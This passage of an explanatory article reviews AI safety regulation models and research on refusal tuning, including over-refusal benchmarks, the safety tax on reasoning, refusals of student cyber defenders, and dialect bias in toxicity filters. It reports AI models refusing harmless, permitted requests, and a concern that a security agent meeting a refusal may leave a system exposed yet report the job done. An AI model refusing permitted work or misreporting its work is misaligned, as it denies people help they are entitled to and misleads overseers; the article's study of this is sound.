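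The table compares several standards. The first and last rows are Laufer and colleagues' figures, and the others are illustrations from the same formulas.

| Minimum standard | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the maker | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
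| 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict standard for the specialist alone makes the product safer. The maker has to contribute enough to keep the specialist from losing money and leaving, but it contributes no more than that and takes all the profit.

In the last row, both companies earn more under a rule that only restricts their choices, because neither could trust the other to choose the same levels without it. If the maker voluntarily went to 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, and the maker would be left with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. A standard for both companies makes the levels binding. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

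In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares the weak standard to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing that the restaurants will have to do them.

Backfiring is a vertical misalignment because it worsens the risk the rule targets. The same rule can also damage competition as a side effect. In the illustration, the specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, and a small company with other expenses might not survive that drop.

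### What the game can and cannot show

The full model also includes performance, and improving one quality may raise or lower the cost of improving the other. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these squared costs, if the companies would have invested in both qualities without regulation, some weak safety standard for the specialist will backfire. If they would have invested nothing in safety, safety cannot fall. Backfiring can also occur when both companies face a standard, but never when only the maker does.

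This result shows, in a simple model, that a minimum standard can do harm because the maker can leave work to a specialist who is legally bound to do it. It doesn't show how often this happens or how large the effect would be. Laufer and colleagues solved one version of the game for 105,651 combinations of standards, but the share that backfires isn't the probability that a real standard would backfire, because regulators don't pick standards at random. Laufer says that the model doesn't measure any existing law or settle whether policymakers should use audits, taxes or liability.

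The game's results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. It represents safety as a single number that the regulator can check, and it assumes the specialist can only add to the maker's work. In practice, adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. The game also omits other reasons a maker might have to invest, such as fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Most of the analysis has only one specialist, and Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition would change the result.

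The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both the makers of general AI models and the companies that build applications on them, so it looks more like the last row of the table than the second. Whether it works that way depends on how demanding each set of duties is, which the model can't predict.

### Can procedural rules avoid the conflict?

Herbosch argues that the choice between safety and innovation is largely a false one. The article compares two extremes, the AI Act and a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Herbosch finds that both serve people badly when an AI system injures or discriminates against them. The AI Act imposes heavy duties on systems in its high-risk categories, even when a particular system is fairly safe, and few on other systems that can do similar harm. Victims already struggle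 because the developer holds the evidence they need, if anyone has kept it, and the ban would not have changed that.

Herbosch proposes a small set of procedural safeguards tied to existing law. Developers would document how their systems perform, how they tested them and what they did to improve them, and more advanced models would need closer monitoring. Another example is an Illinois law that requires employers to tell job applicants when they use AI, since people can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Herbosch argues that such duties cost little, while substantive rules limit what kinds of AI a company can build. Herbosch likens this approach to the Pareto principle, the idea that a small share of the effort often produces most of the results, but the analogy doesn't measure what the safeguards would cost or achieve.

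Keeping test records should avoid or reduce several of the conflicts above. It doesn't make a system less accurate, and it should be a smaller obstacle for a new company than a licence. Records would also help a regulator apply the shared standard in Laufer and colleagues' model, since a regulator who sees only the finished product can't tell how much of its safety came from the maker.

The privacy example is harder because an agency that documents every decision in detail still can't compare approval rates across groups unless it records each applicant's group. Recording this makes the privacy problem worse, since the agency then holds more sensitive data. The AI Act addresses this with an exemption that lets developers of high-risk systems process personal data to correct bias. The exemption is narrow, as Herbosch would want, but it goes beyond procedure because European lawmakers decided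 that equal treatment justified some loss of privacy. Limiting who sees the data and how long they keep it can reduce that loss, but a leak would still expose the people in the file.

Even with the data, someone has to decide what counts as fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and the 80 highest scores belong to 50 men and 30 women. An employer who treats equal scores equally hires those 80 people, but the women's hiring rate is only 60% of the men's, which fails the 80% rule. To pass it, the employer could hire 44 men and 36 women, but six men would lose their places to women with lower scores and could complain of discrimination. Herbosch notes that the AI Act doesn't specify which measure of fairness applies. Good records would show which measure the employer chose, but not which one a court would accept. Herbosch leaves room for narrow substantive rules where existing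 law has gaps, and the choice of a fairness measure is one of those gaps.

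## Experiments on refusal tuning

Researchers can test the effects of refusal tuning directly, whereas Laufer and colleagues had to assume how companies would respond to a rule. They train copies of a model on different safety data and count each copy's refusals. Most of the models are small, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, which keeps the experiments affordable.

### Why refusals spill over

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a common recipe to fine-tune three open-weight models, training each on 20,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test requests. But the refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded harmful also rose above 20%.

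One of their examples is "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a program written in the language Python. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that Llama-2, a model from 2023, refused a version of this question, replying that it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

A toy model shows how refusal training can affect harmless requests. In it, a program gives every word a weight, starting at zero, and adds up the weights in a request to get a refusal score. One training step on "how to kill a neighbour", with refusal as the correct response, raises the weight of each of its five words by 1, so the request now scores 5. "How to kill a Python process" shares four of those words and scores 4, although nobody trained the program to refuse it. "How does a hurricane form" shares two and scores 2.

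A language model uses learned features of whole passages instead of single words, but the principle is similar. Let x be a request in the training data and x′ some other request. Lu and colleagues use the approximation

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how strongly a training step on one request affects the model's response to the other. In the toy model, K is the number of shared words. When they estimated K for samples of 25 requests of each kind, it was high between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and it stayed high throughout training. The recipe taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two apart. In the smallest model, even the probability of refusing an ordinary request reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

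### Two error rates

Studies of refusal tuning measure both kinds of error:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests that get a harmful answer ÷ harmful requests tested

In May 2026, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reported both rates for 21 open-weight models, based on more than 7 million responses. The table gives results for four of the models on the OR-Bench benchmark.

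| Model | False refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B refused the fewest harmless requests of the four models, but it gave harmful answers to almost 30% of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B complied with about as few harmful requests as Qwen-2.5-7B, but it refused 14 times as many harmless ones. Airavata-7B often refused harmless requests and often complied with harmful ones, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe.

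Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was practically zero (−0.03). With so few models, chance could still hide a moderate correlation in either direction. The models also come from different developers, who use different data and methods. When Lu and colleagues followed a single model through training, refusals of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes rose together. Both findings can be true. Some developers have a much better approach than others, but within a given approach, more safety training can still mean more false refusals.

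Results for the Llama models suggest the same trade-off. On OR-Bench, the false refusal rate fell from 11.12% for Llama-3-8B to 3.67% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, while harmful compliance rose from 0.30% to 0.46% and then 4.36%. These figures fit poorly with the audit's own conclusion that refusal and compliance are fairly stable within a model family.

False refusals are also easier to measure than harmful compliance. Two language models acted as judges in the audit and classified every response. Their estimates correlated at 0.99 for false refusal rates but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. On another benchmark, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial or indirect help, or that came with a warning.

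XSTest, from 2023, and OR-Bench, from 2024, are early benchmarks for false refusals. XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, along with unsafe prompts of similar structure for comparison. For OR-Bench, a language model generated about 80,000 prompts from lists of harmful-sounding words, and other models checked that the prompts were harmless. The hardest 1,319 prompts form a subset.

XSTest is now largely obsolete. Four of the models in the audit, including Qwen-2.5-72B, refused none of its harmless prompts, and Qwen-2.5-72B also gave no harmful answers to the unsafe ones. Researchers have also begun to train models on XSTest prompts, so a good score may only mean that a model was trained on the test.

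### Which parts of the training data cause false refusals

In March 2026, Xue and colleagues tested their idea that harmless wording becomes a cue for refusal. They took the harmful requests from a training set and had another model, GPT-4o, remove the harmful intent while keeping everything else. They call what is left a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally.

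Before refusal tuning, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Xue and colleagues then reworded the requests in stages, dropping more of the original details each time. The model refused less often as the requests moved further from the training example, but it still refused 96% of them at the last stage.

The usual remedy is to add harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared two such mixtures, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with only 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. With the general instructions, the model refused 57% of everyday requests, up from 5% before tuning, and 96% of school mathematics problems, up from zero. With the 248 examples, it refused 21% of the everyday requests and 1% of the mathematics problems.

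The toy model behaves the same way. A training step that rewards a helpful answer to "describe a hurricane" lowers the score of only one word in "how to kill a neighbour". That request still scores 4, and the Python question scores 3. If the step instead rewards a helpful answer to the Python question, it lowers the scores of all six words in that question. The question then scores −2 and the harmful request scores 1, so the program can separate them.

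The harmful request's own score has dropped from 5 to 1, though, which leaves less room for error. The matched examples had a similar drawback in the real model. On one set of harmful requests, the share the model answered fell from 86% to 1% with the general instructions, but only to 8% with the matched examples.

These figures are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than for how a commercial model would behave. Xue and colleagues started from an "uncensored" model that complied with most harmful requests, and no company would release a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In most of their tests, their method did not reduce false refusals below the starting level, although they write that it does. On everyday requests, for example, false refusals rose from 5% to 21%.

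In September 2026, *Refuse without Refusal* reported experiments that varied the training responses but kept the requests the same. A typical training response begins with a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives the reason. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

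| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% | 2% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 4% |

A model trained only on reasons still declines to help someone blow up a house, by explaining why this is illegal and dangerous. But it will explain how to blow up a balloon, which the model trained on full refusals would not do.

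The last row of the table is the most surprising. "Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal, yet putting it at the start of every safety response did nearly as much damage as an apology. Repetition therefore seems to be part of the cause. If every response to a harmful request opens with the same words, a model can learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains a suspicious word. Using 15 different refusal statements helped, raising the share of harmless prompts answered to 55%, still well short of 71%.

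Another experiment linked the effect to particular words. The researchers added the refusal statement only when a training request contained a chosen word, as about 51 of the 256 requests did. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that were answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for the other words mostly held steady. The drop for "kill" was smaller, from 82% to 76%, which is a difference of three answers because each word had 50 test questions.

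The improvement came with a small loss of safety. On the harmful requests in the table, compliance rose from 2% to 6%, and from zero to 6% for Mistral-7B. On four other sets of requests, including some worded to get around refusals, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on full refusals.

### When the model has seen the right answer

A model may keep refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even after training on such requests paired with correct, helpful answers. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the training updates. Harmful examples shift the model's weights in similar directions because their refusals are so alike, while harmless examples shift them in more varied directions because they need different answers.

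Repetition gives the refusals an advantage. In an extreme case, 200 pushes of size 1 in exactly the same direction add up to 200, while 100 pushes of size 1 in unrelated directions add up to only about 10, the square root of 100. To trace the effect on one harmless request, Chen and colleagues define a margin:

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer).

When m rises, the model moves closer to refusing. The paper shows that a training step on harmful examples raises m if the shared refusal direction pulls the request more strongly towards a refusal than all other directions pull it back. Measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat suggested that it usually does. The model also seemed to separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes at the 13th of its 32 layers, then mix them up again in later layers. The evidence for this second observation is weaker because it comes from flattening the model's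 internal states into a two-dimensional picture.

Their remedy removes the part of the updates from harmless lookalikes that lies along the shared refusal direction, and leaves the updates from harmful examples unchanged. An extra training goal keeps the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request apart. They trained three models on 500 examples each. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first answered 26% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised this to 66%, and the new method raised it to 77%. In one safety test, the model responded safely to 96% of the requests both before and after training with the new method.

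Most of the gain came from including 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with good answers, which any developer can do. Some of these prompts came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, but the method also improved results on two benchmarks it had not drawn on. All three models are old by the standards of 2026.

### Does refusal tuning weaken reasoning?

False refusals affect people whose requests look dangerous, but if refusal tuning also makes a model worse at reasoning, everyone who uses it is worse off. This concern applies especially to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps to work through a problem before they answer.

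In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with short, direct refusals. The share of harmful requests to which it gave harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average score on three tests of mathematics and science also fell, from 63.4 to 32.5. The model had scored 40.8 before its reasoning training. When the refusals included long chains of reasoning, the average fell only to 56.3, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful requests.

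This contradicted the developers of the second dataset, who had reported that training on it improved reasoning in some tests. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) went further and included the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax.

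Later experiments reproduced the loss and found ways to avoid most of it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the direct-refusal training on three smaller models. When they let training change every weight, safety improved and reasoning suffered, as before. They then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers, the smallest LoRA correction multiplies one column of 5,000 numbers by one row of 5,000, so training can adjust only 10,000 numbers.

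The small correction made the models about as safe as full training did and left their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops in a few cases. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal is a simple behaviour that needs only a small change, and that full training disturbs the weights in many unnecessary directions. The method didn't work when they applied it to an ordinary chat model instead of a reasoning model.

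The source of the safety examples may matter too. One of the models in the 2025 study lost only one point on a science test after training on long refusals, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss was small because a closely related model had written the refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on a similar idea by having the model write its own safety examples, and reports a good balance of safety and reasoning in two families of models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a different approach, which freezes the weights that are critical for reasoning before safety training begins.

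Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculate one update that would improve safety, gₛ, and one that would improve reasoning, gᵣ. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

new gₛ = gₛ − (gₛ·gᵣ / |gᵣ|²) gᵣ, whenever gₛ·gᵣ is negative.

Suppose gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the new safety update is (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). It still improves safety but no longer works against reasoning.

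In November 2026 Sun and colleagues compared this method with five others on a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. The untuned model averaged 73.4 on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The other methods lowered this average by between 0.8 and 9 points, and the new one raised it by 0.5. On a model half the size, the new method lowered the average by 0.7. These small differences mean little, since one of the tests has only 30 questions and a single answer on it moves the average by 0.67. Sun and colleagues write that their method eliminates the safety tax, but their proof allows a small loss.

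The halving of the average score in 2025 therefore seems to result from a crude form of training, though several newer methods still cause a smaller loss. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Safety training can preserve a model's reasoning ability and still make it refuse too many harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested one model for false refusals on three benchmarks. On average, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% after their reasoning-preserving training. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, but also lowered the safety score from 99% to 96%. The resulting false refusal rate was still almost five times the original, which is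 poor for a method that protects reasoning so well. However, the original model responded safely to only 52% of harmful requests, so leaving it untuned was not a good alternative.

### Training methods that reduce false refusals

Defenders of refusal tuning can reply that false refusals come from bad training and that better training removes them. The matched examples, the rewritten responses and the corrected updates all partly support this reply. Two further methods do more than change which examples the model sees.

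Contrastive refinement, a method from Lu and colleagues, adds a stage before refusal tuning that trains the model to separate its internal representations of harmful requests from those of harmless lookalikes. This lowers K, so later training to refuse harmful requests is less likely to carry over to harmless ones. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, adding this stage to ordinary refusal tuning reduced the false refusal rate from 41% to 15% for Llama-3-8B and from 66% to 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell slightly, from 93% to 91% for Llama and from 95% to 94% for Qwen.

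The extra stage also caused some loss of knowledge. Llama-3-8B's score on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and another model, used as a judge, rated its answers better than those of the ordinarily tuned version only 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues later tested contrastive refinement on three other models to compare it with their own method. Knowledge again fell slightly, but the benefit was less consistent. Gemma-7B answered 72% of the harmless XSTest prompts after contrastive refinement and 81% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same lookalikes.

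The best evidence from a commercial developer concerns safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company trains the model to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow. A separate model scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation without operational details scores 0.6 and 1. Their respective rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation.

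OpenAI trained two versions of a model, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with a new kind of safety training, and kept everything else the same. Outside reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 requests from real ChatGPT users, most likely to involve illegal activity or something close to it. They rated 90% of the new version's answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 requests related to biological risks, OpenAI's automatic grader rated the two equally safe, and the new version about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

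These gains only partly reflect fewer false refusals. On the company's main test, helpfulness improved only a little for harmless and dual-use requests and most for malicious ones, where a warning or a safe alternative earns more points than a bare refusal. The company measured helpfulness only for answers graded as safe, and its main results don't include a false refusal rate. The new version also broke the safety rules slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal activity, though OpenAI thinks those answers were probably less harmful.

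Safe completion can also give an honest user less help. In the firework example, OpenAI's older model o3 gave full technical details when the wording was neutral and refused when it sounded suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even when the wording was neutral, and suggested official standards and a licensed expert instead. This is more consistent, but a professional who needed the calculation would no longer get it. A count of refusals could miss this loss because GPT-5 still offered some help.

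### From test prompts to real users

False refusal benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that researchers chose because a model might wrongly refuse them. They don't measure how often users make such requests, which also affects how often a model will wrongly refuse them. If a model refuses 20% of these requests, someone for whom they make up 1% of all requests will have one request in 500 wrongly refused. A security professional for whom they make up half will have one in ten refused.

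Even the 20% figure depends on who wrote the prompts. In the audit, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 1.6% of those in XSTest, while Teuken-7B, a European model, refused 4.6% in OR-Bench and 11.1% in XSTest. Neither benchmark was designed to represent what people ask, so there is no reason to prefer one benchmark's ranking of the two models to the other's. All the prompts in the audit were in English, although several of the models were built mainly for other languages.

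Test prompts also tend to be short, standalone questions. A real user may ask how to kill a computer program after discussing it for an hour, and that context should make the question easier to understand. Researchers can also decide that a prompt is harmless because they wrote it, while a developer has to judge a user's prompt from the text alone.

OpenAI avoided part of the problem by using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. But it chose prompts that touched on safety, so the refusal rate on them doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal. It also had to judge from the prompt alone what each user planned to do with the answer. A random sample of all requests would give a better estimate of everyday false refusals, but only the developer can draw one. For a deployed product, the estimate would also have to include requests that a separate classifier blocks,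 which experiments on a model's own training leave out.

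## Who is wrongly refused: security defenders, dialect speakers and minority groups

Test prompts written by researchers can't show how often people are refused at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 real requests for help that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this American contest, student teams keep a computer network running while professional hackers attack it. The students had permission to defend these systems, so the paper counts every refusal as a mistake.

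### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B together refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, though it is unclear whether all three received the same requests. Campbell and colleagues counted flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers that avoided usable detail.

The rate depended heavily on the task.

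| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Security defenders can check a system's logs for signs of trouble without using much of an attacker's vocabulary, but those who analyze malware have to ask how it works, as someone who wants to write malware might. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan private code for common weaknesses, which could be a legitimate test or the first step of a break-in.

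Campbell and colleagues listed 11 attack terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest. They call the two sets of requests semantically equivalent, but the requests were not matched pairs, and those with attack terms may also have asked for riskier things.

Attack terms can explain only a small part of the refusals. If q is the share of requests that contained one, then

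30.5q + 11.2(1 − q) = 12.2, so q ≈ 5%.

That is roughly 120 requests, which produced fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier given only a request's attack terms and claims of permission ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One given a numerical summary of the whole request did so 83% of the time. The models therefore seem to react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones more than to particular forbidden words.

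### Why saying "I'm authorized" may backfire

Some students said in their requests that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders) or that the exercise was authorized. The models refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim may confirm that a request is sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate it with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers. Another possibility is that students mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous, in which case the claim would accompany refusals without causing them.

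To test this, the researchers had a language model remove the claim of permission from the requests while keeping the technical content the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the study's best evidence that the claim itself makes refusal more likely, but the published rates imply that only about 140 requests contained such a claim, so the fall amounts to about 11 refusals.

The rewriting also changed more than it should have. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, "to train our cyber athletes". The new version said "to enhance our skills" and turned a competition try-out into a challenge. Llama refused the original request but answered the rewritten one. The researchers don't report resending the original requests, and since a model's answers can vary between attempts, some of the improvement may be due to chance.

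Requests with both an attack term and a claim of permission had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but by a similar calculation there were only about ten such requests.

A developer could reasonably have a model ignore such claims, since an attacker can type one as easily as a defender can. It is harder to justify a model that becomes less helpful when an honest user explains the situation. In the blog post *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) adds that models in the study seemed slightly more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way, but this advantage disappeared if the request also contained attack terms or a claim of permission.

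### How reliable the competition figures are

Campbell and colleagues used software that searched the responses for phrases typical of refusals. To check it, three of them labelled 200 responses by hand. The software marked 50% as refusals, the people marked 35%, and they agreed on 80% of the responses. This implies that 35 of the 100 responses the software marked weren't refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100.

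The paper concludes that its refusal rates are upper bounds. But in the full data, the software marked only 12.2% of responses, which leaves far more room for missed refusals. If the error rates from the check hold there, the true rate is

12.2% × 0.65 + 87.8% × 0.05 = 12.3%.

The total would hardly change, but about a third of the 291 responses counted as refusals would be miscounted. These errors may be more common in some tasks than in others. For example, one of the search phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware.

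Software also sorted the requests into tasks by keyword, checking for log analysis last. A request that mentioned both malware and logs counted as malware analysis, so the log category contained only requests that matched no other task. This makes its result of zero less surprising.

The competition included no requests from attackers, so the study can't show how much misuse the same refusals prevent. A developer who saw only the request for the password tool might have good reason to decline it. The study also doesn't show that refusals hurt the students' results. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but report no outcome.

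They are most worried about autonomous security agents. A student can rephrase a question or look up the answer, but an agent that meets a refusal halfway through an incident may leave the system exposed and still report that the job is done. This concern is plausible, but the competition data consist of single questions and don't test it.

### Do newer models refuse defenders?

All three models in the competition date from 2024. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) tested current models on defensive and offensive work. In the defensive test, the models searched a fictional company's security records to answer 31 questions about two attacks on it. The offensive test had 39 hacking challenges from public competitions. Each model attempted each question and challenge three times.

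| Model | Refusals in 93 defensive attempts | Refusals in 117 offensive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |

Refusals were rare in the defensive investigation, even for models that refused nearly all the hacking challenges. Claude Fable 5 still earned 88% of the available points. This is much better than the competition results, but the tests aren't comparable. Searching security records is closest to log analysis, which the 2024 models didn't refuse either. This test doesn't show that the 2026 models are more willing to help with system hardening or malware.

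Refusals on offensive security challenges are harder to judge, because they would stop an attacker but also block the students and professional testers who train on these challenges. Anyone refused could also have used DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model that refused none of them and solved 86%.

After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the hacking challenges rose from 9% to 87%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the rise to verification alone, because OpenAI may have changed the system between the two test dates. Verification wouldn't explain why Sol's score on the defensive test fell from 91% to 79% over the same period.

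### How one rule can produce unequal error rates

A filter can apply the same rule to everyone and still wrongly refuse some groups far more often. Suppose it blocks every request that contains a certain word. The word appears in 0.5% of the general public's harmless requests and 30% of security defenders', and defenders send 1% of all harmless requests. The overall false refusal rate is then 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.8%. A developer who checks only this average will think the filter works well, even though it refuses almost a third of defenders' harmless requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions* recommends that developers consider how often legitimate users make each kind of request, which would reveal this problem.

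The same arithmetic applies to speakers of a dialect or members of a minority group whose everyday words also appear in abusive text. But a dialect speaker may mean nothing rude by a word that sounds rude to outsiders, so a model that understood the dialect perfectly would not misread the request. A security defender who writes "payload" usually does mean part of an attack, and even a model that understood the request perfectly couldn't tell from it whether the writer was a defender.

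### Toxicity filters and African American English

Researchers noticed this problem in filters for offensive language before chatbots were common. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and write. A public toxicity detector scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which has the same meaning, at 95%.

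Such detectors learn from examples labelled by paid workers. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The first wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English, the varieties more typical of White Americans. The second wrongly marked 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. It also missed 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that workers had labelled as hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

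These error rates are accurate only if the workers' labels were right, so Sap and colleagues tested the labels too. They showed 1,351 tweets to different groups of workers. Workers who saw only the text thought 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, but the experiment shows that a label depends on what the worker knows about the writer. A classifier trained on labels from workers who saw only the text would learn their misunderstandings too.

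Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied the same problem in language models. They used several methods to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce less offensive text, then measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned a minority, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

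Xu and colleagues give two causes. Workers who don't know the dialect mislabel it as abuse, and words for minority groups appear often in abusive posts because much real abuse is aimed at them. Better-informed workers could correct the first problem, but even if every label is correct, a model can still learn to associate the word "Muslim" with abuse. Part of the damage probably also arose because the researchers trained the models on online comments and tested them on tweets.

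A developer can also remove offensive text before training begins. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose creators had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. It was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several concerned subjects such as same-sex marriage.

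African American English was already scarce in C4 before the blocklist removed any pages. It made up 0.07% of the pages that survived, and the removal rates imply that it was only about 0.11% beforehand. These figures are uncertain because software inferred each page's dialect from its words, without information about the author. Still, losing two-fifths of its text does more harm to a group with so little, because a model trained on what is left has fewer chances to learn how the group's members write.

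### When users say who they are

Toxicity classifiers and blocklists affect people through the words they use, but users may also tell a chatbot their age, politics or ethnicity. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with conversations that introduced an imaginary user and then made a request the model might refuse. Some requests were for political arguments and others were for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests.

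The clearest effect concerned political views.

| Refusal rate | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a conservative argument | 44% | 76% |
| Request for a liberal argument | 68% | 40% |

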